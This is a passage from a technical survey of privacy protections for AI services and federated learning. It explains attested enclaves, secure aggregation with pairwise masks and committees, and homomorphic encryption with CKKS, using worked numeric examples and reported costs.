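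The device checks Intel's signature, compares the measurements with published values, and confirms that the attestation covers the public key it received. If any check fails, it sends nothing. Otherwise, it uses Diffie-Hellman key agreement to derive a session key that the enclave can also derive, encrypts the prompt, and sends it through the gateway. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with the same session key. Before sending the answer, the enclave erases the prompt and the model's intermediate results, because an intruder could reconstruct the prompt from those results.

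The checks are only as strict as the policy on the device. OpenPcc's prototype accepts a processor even when Intel reports its firmware as out of date. This keeps the service available while the host installs updates, but admits machines with known flaws. A bank might reasonably refuse them and put up with more interruptions.

Attestation doesn't hide who sent a prompt. The enclave's operator can still see the sender's network address, which may reveal that a particular law firm is using the service, and when. Apple's service and OpenPcc therefore send requests through a relay run by another company. The relay can't read the prompt, and it removes the sender's address before forwarding the prompt for the enclave to read. This hides the sender's identity only if the two companies don't combine their records.

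Few users will inspect an enclave's measurement themselves. Their app does it for them, and the company that provides the AI service often supplies the app too. A dishonest update could make the app skip the checks. Enclaves therefore help most when outsiders also examine the app, or when a business writes its own client.

### What the protection costs

Tests of OpenPcc measured the performance overhead of its protections by comparing the full system with the same service on the same hardware with the protections switched off. The tests ran Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one H100. They took one measurement for each of the 16 combinations of 4 prompt lengths and 4 batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles at once).

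| Measure | Result with enclaves |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first word of an answer, median | 6.73% longer |
| The same, for one very short prompt alone | 28.9% longer |
| The same, for the longest prompts in the largest batch | 2,722 ms, against 2,700 ms |
| Speed of the rest of the answer, median | 3.78% slower |
| Collecting and verifying an attestation | About 2 seconds, once per session |

The relative overhead is highest for short prompts because the model does little computation compared with the fixed work of setting up and encrypting a request. A device can reuse an attestation result until it expires, typically after five minutes, which avoids an intolerable 2-second wait on every request. Spread over 100 requests, attestation adds about 22 milliseconds to each.

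If the 3.78% slowdown held at scale, a provider with 1,000 GPUs would need about 39 more to generate text at the same rate, which seems a small addition for hiding prompts from its own staff. The slowdown might be larger for a leading model, which runs on many GPUs, because the test used only one and encrypting the traffic between GPUs could add to the delay. The H100 is also no longer Nvidia's newest chip, and the slowdown may be smaller or larger on later ones.

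Chat services often keep the intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation at each new message. An enclave service that erases them also has to repeat this work, which a test with separate requests probably doesn't capture. The service could instead keep them encrypted inside the enclave until the conversation ends, but an intruder would then have longer to steal them.

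### Services in use

Apple, Google and Meta run AI models in enclaves or similar protected environments, mainly for tasks too heavy for a phone, such as summarising text or generating images. Cohere sells businesses a similar service, Model Vault Encrypted. It runs in Intel or AMD enclaves with Nvidia GPUs in confidential computing mode, and the customer's software does not connect if attestation fails.

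OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of business customers was testing its Private Inference service. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company lists the service as an alpha and has not given a general release date. OpenAI is still adding the protected computing capacity that a wider launch would need.

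Smaller providers such as Phala and NEAR AI built their businesses around enclaves earlier, and both suffered breaches in November 2026. Miller estimates that enclave providers together handle at most 0.5% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a popular marketplace for access to AI models, and that the rest goes to ordinary servers.

The services also differ in how much outsiders can verify. OpenPcc's June 2026 survey of existing designs found that Apple publishes the software images its servers run but only part of the source code, so researchers can examine the software but can't rebuild it. Google published neither for its private inference service. OpenPcc also objects that Apple designs the chips, vouches for them and operates the service, so a dishonest Apple could forge all the evidence. This objection seems weaker for iPhone owners, who already rely on Apple for their phones, than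 for a hospital buying a service. Systems built on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware avoid this problem because the company that runs the service doesn't make the chips.

A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, says these services have real benefits but fall short of end-to-end encryption between two people's devices. Users must still trust the chip maker, whoever runs the relay, and any system that monitors for abuse. That is a fair description. Instead of trusting one company's staff, the user trusts several organisations, some of which have little reason to spy on that user, and gets evidence about the software that no contract could provide.

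### A key service for federated learning

In federated learning, data may arrive long before anyone processes it, and the enclave that will process it may not yet exist. Meta's Papaya system avoids this problem by having each phone communicate with an enclave that is already running. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how the phone receives an attestation covering the enclave's program, its settings and a Diffie-Hellman value. The phone checks all three, derives a shared secret and sends its data. This design requires an enclave to be running whenever a phone is ready to send data, and if the data later passed through several enclaves, the phone would need some assurance about each.

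Google's *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) puts a key service between the phones and the processing. The service itself runs in an enclave, and phones check only that service, which then checks every other enclave on their behalf. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the production version, which Google first used to collect statistics and which now also trains Gboard's models:

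1. The key service runs on a group of enclaves, which generate key pairs and keep the private keys in their memory.
2. A phone downloads a public key, the service's attestation and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. It checks that both the service's software and the policy appear in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties the ciphertext to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage. Its part is then over.
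4. Days later, the operator starts the enclaves that will process the data. Each sends its attestation to the key service, which releases the decryption keys only if the software matches the policy.
5. The approved program trains the model, adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and releases the result.

Without the public log, the operator could show auditors a strict policy and give a particular phone a lax one. For model training, the policy contains the full text of the training program and fingerprints of the software that runs it. The operator can still supply some settings, and some of the steps that process each phone's data, without publishing them. Daly and colleagues argue that this is safe because auditors can read how the public program uses those inputs and confirm that the noise protects the output whatever the inputs are.

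The key service also has to keep a record of what the program has already released. Otherwise, the operator could run the program repeatedly on the same uploads, each time getting the true total plus fresh noise with variance σ², and average the results. The average of k results would have noise with variance only σ²/k, so 100 runs would cut the typical error to a tenth. To prevent this, the program can release a result only if the key service records the release at the same moment.

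Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its state after every round and releases a model every tenth round. If the machine fails during round 206, a replacement may resume from the saved state of round 200 or any later one. It must not resume from round 199, because it would then release the round 200 model a second time with different noise.

A dishonest operator might try to erase these records instead. The key service therefore keeps them in the same replicated memory as the decryption keys. Restarting the whole group of enclaves would wipe the records, but it would also destroy the keys and make the uploads unreadable. Phones can send new data if this happens, so the arrangement suits short-lived uploads far better than it would suit the only key to a valuable model.

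The keys also expire, so if they last 30 days and the operator collects data for 6, training has to finish within the remaining 24. An operator might set the service's clock back to keep keys from expiring, but new keys would carry expiry dates that had already passed, and phones would refuse them. If the operator set the clock far forward, phones would reject new keys as not yet valid, and the service would erase old keys early. Cheu and colleagues still call the time limit a best effort, because outsiders can't verify it.

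In a comparison with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English keyboard model trained with the new system matched one trained with the old system on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The limit on what the model could reveal about any one device also tightened from 0.641 to 0.215 on a standard scale of differential privacy, where lower is better. Part of the gain comes from having all the uploads before training starts, which lets the program space out each phone's contributions as evenly as possible and use less noise for the same guarantee.

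These results on a real product are encouraging, but the largest model had only 10 million parameters, a 50,000th of the size of a model with 500 billion. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs in the enclaves. Google's guarantee depends on the chip maker and the operator not colluding, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing, memory access patterns or the length of encrypted data. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents.

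### Combining enclaves with masked updates

A successful attack on the Gboard enclaves could expose the phones' raw examples. Some designs use cryptography to hide individual contributions even from the enclave. In *SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026), participants send protected updates that the server can combine only into a total. An enclave then processes the total in plaintext and adds noise, so the server never sees the exact total either.

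The division of labour also reduces the enclave's work. An enclave that decrypted every update would need to communicate with each participant and store a key for each, whereas the SCALE-FL enclave handles only the total. Brody and colleagues report that their protections add 1% overhead to ordinary federated learning.

In May 2026, Google announced a related system, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). Each phone sends a single encrypted message and can then disconnect. The server adds up the ciphertexts, and small committees of phones hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt the noisy total. The server's part runs inside an enclave so that outsiders can verify the code, but individual contributions stay encrypted even in the enclave's memory. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's SafetyCore, which supports on-device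 protection from unwanted content, works in practice.

An attacker who broke the enclave in either design would still have to break the cryptography to read one participant's data. However, these protocols can only add numbers, while the Gboard enclaves can run any Python program that the phones' policy allows, including a complete training run on raw examples. Gascón and Raykova say that Google is exploring how to extend their protocol to other computations.

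## Masking each update so that only the sum can be read

Federated averaging needs little more than addition. The aggregator uses only the sum of the updates, so nobody needs to be able to read an individual update. Secure aggregation removes the ability to do so, which prevents employees from misusing it and courts from ordering its use. Each participant adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel only when the aggregator adds up the updates from the whole group.

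*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that most later work starts from. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns from text messages. The company would find out that someone in a large group had typed a certain word, but not who.

If enough participants colluded with the aggregator, it could still unmask the other participants' updates. The claim is therefore that a participant need not trust anyone in particular. This is weaker than a claim that they need not trust anyone at all, but much stronger than a guarantee that depends on one company or one chip.

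A simpler design would split every update between two servers run by separate organisations, neither of which could read it alone. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, point out that the second organisation would have to be independent of the first and able to process all the data. Most research on phones has therefore assumed a single server. Bonawitz and colleagues send every message between phones through that server, and aim to keep each phone's traffic below twice what it would be if the phone sent its update unmasked.

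### Masks that cancel

Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 have the updates 5, 8 and 2, and everyone calculates modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100. Each pair agrees on a secret mask: 37 for participants 1 and 2, 64 for participants 1 and 3, and 20 for participants 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered participant adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it from theirs.

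| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 37 + 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | − 37 + 20 | 91 |
| 3 | 2 | − 64 − 20 | 18 |

The three values add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100, which is the sum of the updates. The aggregator learns nothing else from them. Updates of 10, 4 and 1 with masks of 60, 36 and 47 would have produced the same 6, 91 and 18, and so would any other updates that add up to 15, given suitable masks. Because the participants chose their masks at random, the aggregator has no reason to prefer one of these sets of updates over another.

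A real update is a long list of fractions. The masks work only on whole numbers, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes, so each phone first scales and rounds its update. The modulus must also exceed the largest possible sum. With updates of 40, 50 and 30, the aggregator in the example would get 20 instead of 120. To give more weight to hospitals with more patients, each hospital can multiply its update by its number of patients and append that number as one further entry. The aggregator then learns both totals and can divide the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of patients.

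Each pair of phones needs a fresh mask as long as the update, but exchanging masks that long would take far too much data, so the pair uses Diffie-Hellman key agreement to derive a short shared secret, the seed. Both phones then expand the seed into the mask with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose long output looks random to anyone without the seed.

This saving makes the protection depend on how much computing power the attacker has. An aggregator that kept the public keys and masked updates might unmask the updates years later with a large quantum computer, which could break Diffie-Hellman. Zhu, Wan and Caire study masks that would withstand unlimited computing power in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026). They derive lower bounds on the randomness and communication that such masks require when participants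 may drop out.

### When a participant drops out

If participant 3 disconnects before sending anything, the aggregator has only 6 and 91, which add up to 97. The masks 64 and 20 have not cancelled. Subtracting them gives 97 − 84 = 13, the sum of 5 and 8.

Participants 1 and 2 could reveal those two masks when asked. But in a large group, some of the participants asked would drop out too, leaving more masks to remove, and in the worst case recovery would take as many rounds as there are participants. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having every participant hand out shares of its private key in advance, using a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

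Shamir's scheme can split a secret so that any two of three people can recover it. It uses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and each person gets one point on the line. If the secret is 42 and the slope is 23, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 65, 88 and 10, calculated modulo the prime number 101. Anyone with the first two shares can subtract 65 from 88 to find the slope, 23, then subtract 23 from 65 to recover 42. For every possible secret, exactly one line passes through a given share, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

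For a threshold of *t* shares, the line becomes a curve,

f(z) = secret + a₁z + a₂z² + … + a_{t−1}z^{t−1},

with random coefficients *a*. Any *t* points determine the curve, whereas *t* − 1 points leave every secret equally possible.

Sharing the private key requires less data than sharing the masks themselves. The aggregator already has everyone's public keys, so once it recovers the private key of a participant who dropped out, it can recompute all of that participant's pairwise masks.

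### The self-mask

The aggregator cannot tell a slow phone from a disconnected one. Suppose it gives up on participant 3, collects the shares of that participant's private key and works out the masks, 64 and 20. Then participant 3's masked value, 18, arrives. Adding 84 gives 102, which is 2 modulo 100, and 2 is participant 3's update. A dishonest aggregator could learn the update deliberately by falsely claiming that participant 3 had dropped out.

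Each participant therefore adds another mask, the self-mask, which it generates from its own random seed. It hands out shares of this seed as well. If the self-masks are 11, 72 and 50, the three participants send 17, 63 and 68. These add up to 148, which is 48 modulo 100, and subtracting the self-masks gives 15 as before.

If participant 3 drops out, the aggregator has 17 + 63 = 80. It removes the leftover pairwise masks, 64 and 20, and the self-masks of participants 1 and 2, and again gets 13. If participant 3's 68 then arrives late, the aggregator can add 84 to cancel the pairwise masks and get 52. But 52 is the update plus a self-mask that the aggregator doesn't know, so the update could be any number.

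For each participant, the aggregator may collect shares of the self-mask seed or shares of the private key, but never both. If the participant's update is in the sum, the aggregator needs only the seed, because the pairwise masks cancel or are removed with those of the dropouts, leaving the self-mask. If the update is missing, the aggregator needs only the private key, to remove the pairwise masks that others added. With both kinds of share, it could remove every mask from that participant's update, so a phone that follows the protocol never reveals both for the same participant.

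### The protocol round by round

1. **Publishing keys.** Each participant generates two Diffie-Hellman key pairs, one for deriving masks and one for encrypting messages to other participants. It sends both public keys to the aggregator, which forwards them to everyone.
2. **Sharing secrets.** Each participant picks a self-mask seed. It splits this seed and its private masking key into shares, any *t* of which are enough to recover the secret. It encrypts each share for its recipient, and the aggregator delivers the ciphertexts.
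3. **Sending masked updates.** Each participant derives a seed with every other participant who completed the previous step, expands all its seeds into masks and sends its masked update.
4. **Agreeing on who is left.** The aggregator sends out a list of the participants whose updates arrived. Each of them signs the list if it has at least *t* names, and the aggregator passes the signatures round.
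5. **Unmasking.** Each remaining participant sends its shares of the self-mask seeds of everyone on the list, and its shares of the masking keys of those who dropped out after the second step. The aggregator rebuilds these secrets and removes the masks.

In the third step, participant *u* with update x_u sends

y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(s_{u,v}) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(s_{u,v})  (mod R),

where b_u is the self-mask seed, s_{u,v} is the seed that *u* and *v* have in common, PRG is the pseudorandom generator and R is the modulus.

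The two key pairs must be separate because the aggregator may rebuild a masking key at the end. If that key had also encrypted the shares, the aggregator could read shares it was only supposed to deliver. The protocol also needs a public key infrastructure to stop a malicious aggregator from substituting its own keys.

Participants need the fourth step only if the aggregator may be malicious. Such an aggregator might show different lists to different participants to collect combinations of shares that no single list allows. Each list needs *t* signatures, so two lists need 2*t*. Honest participants sign only one list. If *k* of the *n* participants collude and sign both, the aggregator can gather at most *n* + *k* signatures, so the attack fails if 2*t* > *n* + *k*.

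A higher threshold protects against more colluders but requires more participants to stay until the end. With 1,000 participants, a threshold of 667 withstands 333 colluders and 333 dropouts, and the sum contains at least 334 honest updates. Six hospitals that worry about one colluder could set the threshold to 4 and would still finish if two sites went offline.

### What the original protocol cost

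Bonawitz and colleagues calculated in 2017 that, with 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each phone would transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. Most of the increase comes from making the numbers longer. The sum of 1,024 such numbers can need 26 bits, so every masked number takes up 26 bits instead of 16, which alone gives a factor of 1.625. Keys and shares account for the remaining 0.11. With 16,384 participants, the factor rises to 3.62 because each phone handles keys and shares for all the others, but it falls to 1.98 if the updates are 16 times as long.

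The aggregator's computing time was a bigger problem. In a simulation with 1,000 participants and updates of 100,000 numbers, each participant needed about 1.7 seconds of computation, but the aggregator's time depended heavily on how many participants dropped out.

| Dropouts | Masks the aggregator must regenerate | Aggregator's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 4.9 seconds |
| 10% | 90,900 | 181 seconds |
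| 30% | 210,700 | 414 seconds |

The server must remove one self-mask for each participant who stays and, for each dropout, the pairwise masks shared with every participant who stayed. Bonawitz and colleagues ran everything on a single processor thread, so a company with many machines could cut these times considerably.

The wait for phones is harder to shorten. In an example from Bell-Clark and colleagues, suitable phones check in at 10 per second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and by then some of the first may have left. Gascón and Raykova report that Google deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that requiring phones to stay online through several rounds limited its use.

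### Fewer partners and longer-lived keys

In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020), each participant exchanges masks and shares with only a small set of neighbours, and the set grows logarithmically with the number of participants. If the aggregator is honest but curious, each phone does about as much work with a billion participants as it did with a thousand under the original protocol.

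The aggregator also does less work. If each of 1,000 participants has 40 neighbours and 300 drop out, each dropout leaves masks with about 28 remaining neighbours. The aggregator then has to regenerate roughly 8,400 pairwise masks, instead of the 210,000 it would have to regenerate if every pair of participants shared a mask.

The drawback is that a participant's privacy depends on its neighbours rather than on the whole group. If all the neighbours colluded with the aggregator, they could remove the participant's pairwise masks and rebuild its self-mask seed. Choosing neighbours at random makes this very unlikely if colluders are a limited fraction of the total. Bonawitz and colleagues had considered sharing masks only between neighbours but postponed the idea, because an aggregator that knows who shares masks with whom can use this to choose which participants to report as dropouts. If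 removing them splits the group into separate clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster, and the aggregator learns several small sums instead of one large one.

Bell and colleagues' protocol still requires new keys for every sum, although training a model takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. In *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), participants keep their keys and derive new masks from the old secrets and the round number. Reusing the masks would be unsafe because the aggregator could see how an update changed between rounds. If participant 1 in the first example sent an update of 5 and then one of 9 under the same masks, the aggregator would receive 6 and then 10, and would know that the update had risen by 4.

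Flamingo also assigns unmasking to a small committee, the decryptors. An ordinary participant sends one message per round, containing the masked update and encrypted material that the decryptors can jointly decrypt when the aggregator needs it. However, every participant needs a registered public key. The protocol also sets each round's participants in advance and relies on a good proportion of them being online at that time. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this unrealistic for phones, which check in at unpredictable times.

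### One message and a committee

In Willow, the protocol of Bell-Clark and colleagues, each participant makes its mask without a partner. It picks a short key and turns the key into a mask with a function that preserves addition, so the mask for the sum of several keys equals the sum of their masks.

A toy version of the function multiplies the key by 7, modulo 100. The keys 3, 6 and 9 give the masks 21, 42 and 63, which turn the updates 5, 8 and 2 into 26, 50 and 65. These add up to 141, which is 41 modulo 100. Someone who knows only the sum of the keys, 18, can compute the total mask, 18 × 7 = 126, which is 26 modulo 100, and subtract it from 41 to get 15, the sum of the updates. For a long update, anyone could solve such simple equations for the key, so the real function adds small random errors that make this infeasible.

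Before any updates arrive, a committee generates a public key and divides the matching private key among its members. Each participant encrypts its short key with the public key and sends it with its masked update. The aggregator adds up the masked updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the total of the keys. Each phone is needed only until it sends its message, and if it drops out before then, there is nothing to repair.

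A majority of the committee must be honest. But even an honest committee could decrypt a single participant's key if a malicious aggregator submitted that encrypted key in place of the total. One version of Willow therefore adds verifiers, who check that the total includes more than a few contributions and counts none more than once. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the committee's work.

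In tests with updates of 100,000 numbers, each participant uploaded 494 KB, compared with 200 KB for plain 16-bit numbers. Encryption took 8.5 milliseconds, but proving that the short key was properly formed took up to 1.8 seconds. A phone can compute this proof before it has an update to send. Each decryptor exchanged about 124 KB, regardless of update length.

The aggregator needed up to 407 milliseconds per participant, mainly to check the proofs, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds for Flamingo. Even so, Bell-Clark and colleagues put the cost of adding up a million updates of 10 million numbers each at less than 50 US cents of rented processor time. Waiting for phones to return probably costs an operator more. The system Google now uses for SafetyCore has a similar design, with committees of phones that serve infrequently.

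*OPA* (one-shot private aggregation; Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also needs only one message from each participant. Each participant splits its short key among the committee members, who add up their shares and return the totals. *DisAgg* (2026) drops the masks and splits the entire update among a committee of participants. With 100,000 participants on 5G connections, each sending an update of 100,000 numbers, it was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. But each committee member must receive part of every update, so a phone on the committee has much more work than one that handles only short keys. DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator.

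### One secret for the whole training

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines a single mask with secrets that last for all of training. Before the first round, each participant splits one secret among several aggregators. In each round, the participant derives a new mask from that secret and the round number, using the same kind of addition-preserving function as Willow. Each aggregator adds up its shares for the participants who reported. Together, the aggregators use these totals to recover the sum of the secrets, which gives them the total mask.

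With 4,096 participants and eight aggregators, this step took an Aion aggregator 75 milliseconds, compared with 42 seconds for Flamingo. Liu and colleagues wrote both implementations and ran them on one workstation, with updates of only 10,000 numbers, so the exact ratio may differ in production. The difference in scaling is more convincing. When the number of participants rose from 1,024 to 4,096, Flamingo's time grew eightfold, while Aion's hardly changed.

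Aion can also use updates that arrive late. If at least two participants miss the deadline, the aggregators can recover the sum of the late updates in the next round. The original protocol has to discard a late update because the aggregator has already recovered the sender's private key.

Recovering the sum of long-lived secrets creates a new danger, because comparing the sums from two rounds can reveal one participant's secret. In the toy example, the keys add up to 18. If only participants 1 and 2 take part in the next round, their keys add up to 9, and subtraction reveals that participant 3's key is 9. Liu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to assign participants at random to groups that never overlap. The other is to have the aggregators recover only the total mask for the round, never the sum of the secrets. The second method took 85 milliseconds instead of 75 and lets the same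 participant return in later rounds.

The aggregators are a greater concern. With eight aggregators, Aion tolerates two malicious ones, but any three hold enough shares to rebuild a participant's secret and unmask every update that participant has sent since training began. Colluders in the original protocol gain access to only a single round. Aion's protection therefore depends on how separate the organisations that run the aggregators are. Its optional filter for poisoned updates also requires much smaller masks than usual, which hide less.

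### Choosing between the designs

The reported costs come from different machines and update lengths, so they show where each design is expensive rather than which is fastest.

| Design | Messages per participant in each round | Who can help to unmask | Dropouts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 4, or 5 with a malicious aggregator | All participants, for one round | Just under a third, with as many colluders | 1.73 times plain sending, for 1,024 participants |
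| Bell and colleagues | Several | Each participant's neighbours, for one round | A limited fraction | A billion participants at the earlier cost of a thousand |
| Flamingo, by Ma and colleagues | 1, after a setup | A committee | Some of those picked for the round | About 2.5 ms of server time per participant |
| Willow, by Bell-Clark and colleagues | 1 | A committee with an honest majority | Any participants, and part of the committee | 494 KB upload and up to 407 ms of server time per participant |
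| OPA, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou | 1 | A committee | Any participants, and part of the committee | 4.6 times as slow as DisAgg |
| Aion, by Liu and colleagues | 1, after a setup | Several aggregators, for the whole training | Any participants, with late updates still usable | 75 ms per aggregator, for 4,096 participants |

Six hospitals would gain little from the later designs, because they form only 15 pairs and their servers can easily stay online for five messages. With the original protocol, they also don't have to guard secrets for months or find a committee they all trust.

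Sending only one message seems well worth the extra computation for phones, but users then depend on a committee of strangers. Willow works with any committee that has an honest majority, but doesn't specify how to choose one. An aggregator that could pick the members itself might fill the committee with accomplices without users noticing. Flamingo draws its decryptors at random, using a public source of randomness such as Cloudflare's, so the aggregator can't choose them directly. This helps only if most of the candidates are real, independent phones.

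## Computing on encrypted updates and prompts

With most masking protocols, the aggregator learns the sum of the updates, which gives it the new model. Hospitals that hire a cloud company to combine their updates may not want the company to have the model either. With homomorphic encryption, the company can add up ciphertexts and return an encrypted total that only the hospitals can decrypt. A server can also multiply ciphertexts, so in principle it can run a language model on a prompt that it can't read. Homomorphic encryption requires more computing time and larger messages, and someone still has to hold the secret key.

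### How CKKS encrypts a vector

Many of these systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, named after its four inventors. It first encodes a vector as a polynomial whose values at certain fixed points are the vector's entries. For example, when the polynomial has four coefficients, the fixed points are solutions of x⁴ = −1. The expression x − x³ equals √2 at one of these points and −√2 at another, so the polynomial 2 + (x − x³)/√2 equals 3 at the first and 1 at the second, and encodes the vector (3, 1).

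The coefficients have to be whole numbers, so CKKS multiplies them by a scale Δ and rounds them. With Δ = 100, the polynomial becomes 200 + 71x − 71x³, which decodes to (3.004, 0.996). Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies their vectors entry by entry. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses polynomials that have 65,536 coefficients and hold 32,768 numbers each. A system that only adds can skip this encoding and put one number in each coefficient.

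The secret key s is a polynomial with very small coefficients. To encrypt an encoded vector m, the sender picks a random polynomial a and a small random error e, and computes

(c₀, c₁) = (−a s + e + Δm, a),

with all coefficients modulo a large number q. Whoever holds s can compute c₀ + c₁s = Δm + e and divide by Δ, which gives m plus a tiny error.

This example uses single numbers in place of the polynomials. Let q = 10,000, Δ = 100 and s = 7. To encrypt 2.5, the sender picks a = 3,141 and e = 2, and gets the ciphertext (8,265, 3,141). Another sender encrypts 1.2 with a = 2,718 and e = −1, and gets (1,093, 2,718). The aggregator adds the two ciphertexts part by part, which gives (9,358, 5,859). The key holder computes 9,358 + 7 × 5,859 = 50,371, takes the remainder modulo q, which is 371, and divides by Δ to get 3.71. The true sum is 3.7, and the difference of 0.01 comes from the noise.

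As in Willow, the noise stops anyone who knows a plaintext from solving for the key. Cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer couldn't solve for it when there are thousands of coefficients. The noise grows with each addition, so the scale must be large enough to keep the noise from affecting the digits that matter.

Ciphertexts are much larger than the data they encrypt. *SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that a CKKS ciphertext took up 333 kB even when it held a single number, so CKKS makes sense only when it packs thousands of numbers together. Paillier, an older scheme that encrypts numbers one at a time, needed 768 bytes for one number. But for 10,000 numbers, Paillier took 3,926 seconds and 7.7 MB, while CKKS took 0.026 seconds and about 1 MB. The same numbers would fit in 40 kB unencrypted.

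### Who can read an update

In every key arrangement, all but one of the participants can work together to recover the remaining participant's update from the sum. The arrangements differ in what smaller groups can read. The table assumes that all parties follow the protocol but dishonest ones intercept or pool whatever they can.

| Who holds the secret key | One dishonest participant can read | The aggregator and one participant can read | Who else could read single updates |
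|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, who share one key | Any update it intercepts | Every update | Whoever issued the key |
| A separate key server | The sum | The sum | The key server, with the aggregator's help |
| The participants, in shares | The sum | The sum | Enough participants to decrypt, with the aggregator's help |
| Each participant has its own | The sum | The sum | Only all the other participants together |

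### One key for everyone

When participants share a key, setup is simple, decryption needs no cooperation, and dropouts cause no problems. The aggregator holds the ciphertexts but not the key. Participants should see only the encrypted total, because any one of them could decrypt the individual ciphertexts. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) concludes that a shared key is the simplest and most efficient choice, provided each participant has a private channel to the aggregator and nobody colludes.

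*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without private channels in hybrid homomorphic encryption, a method meant for small devices. A device encrypts its update with PASTA, a symmetric cipher, and encrypts only the short PASTA key homomorphically. The server then runs PASTA's decryption with the encrypted key, which turns the symmetric ciphertext into a homomorphic one without exposing the update. The homomorphic scheme is BFV, a relative of CKKS that computes exactly on whole numbers.

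In earlier systems of this kind, all devices had the same BFV key. A dishonest participant who intercepted another participant's message could use the BFV key to decrypt the sender's PASTA key, then use the PASTA key to decrypt the sender's update.

Costa and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, a trusted authority gives Alice and the server a secret mask M. Alice adds M to her PASTA key and encrypts the sum, and the server subtracts M without decrypting. Eve can still decrypt the message, but she gets only the masked key. In the second, Alice encrypts the encrypted key again with the server's public RSA key, so Eve can't remove the outer layer.

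They tested both on MNIST with 12 participants, of whom four trained in each round. The model had about 8,000 parameters and reached 98.35% accuracy with masking, compared with 97.39% for the unprotected version. Masking added almost no running time, but removing the RSA layer took 12 to 19 seconds per participant.

The defences add little overhead, but they solve a narrow problem. An ordinary encrypted connection to the server would also have kept Eve from reading Alice's message. Costa and colleagues assume that Eve doesn't work with the server, and neither defence helps if she does. The trusted authority also issues every PASTA key and the BFV key, so it could decrypt any update it intercepted.

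The hybrid method shifts most of the work to the server. A participant needed about 12 seconds per round, nearly all of it for ordinary training. The server needed about 1,400 seconds per participant to convert the ciphertexts, or about an hour and a half for a round with four participants. If conversion time grows in proportion to model size, converting the 10 million parameters of Gboard's largest model would take about 20 days per participant on the same machine. Faster or parallel hardware would help, but the time would have to fall by a very large factor to be practical.

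### A separate key server

Li and colleagues avoid the shared secret by adding a second server, the key server. It generates the key pair, gives participants only the public key, and keeps the secret key. The aggregator adds up the encrypted updates and sends the total to the key server, which decrypts it and distributes the new model. Participants hold no secret key that could be stolen or misused, and slow devices don't have to decrypt anything.

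The key server can decrypt any individual update it obtains. A dishonest aggregator could also send it one participant's ciphertext in place of the total, and the key server would return that update as if it were the new model. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the aggregator follows the protocol. Their design therefore needs an independent organisation that everyone trusts, and Avent and colleagues thought federated learning would not usually have one.

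*SenseCrypt* also encrypts only part of each update to reduce overhead. Each participant multiplies each parameter by its gradient to estimate how much the model's error would change if that parameter were set to zero. It then encrypts the parameters with the highest estimates and sends the rest in plaintext. The aggregator limits how many parameters each participant encrypts, based on the participant's processor speed or network connection, whichever is more limiting, so that slow devices don't delay the others. It also groups participants with similar data and trains a separate model for each group.

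Li and colleagues use Paillier because each participant selects a different scattered set of parameters to encrypt, so packed CKKS ciphertexts from two participants would not line up. With 20 participants training small image models, selective encryption cut training time by 81% to 89% compared with encrypting everything. Encryption still took the most time. In one profile, a participant spent an average of 87 seconds encrypting and 7 seconds training.

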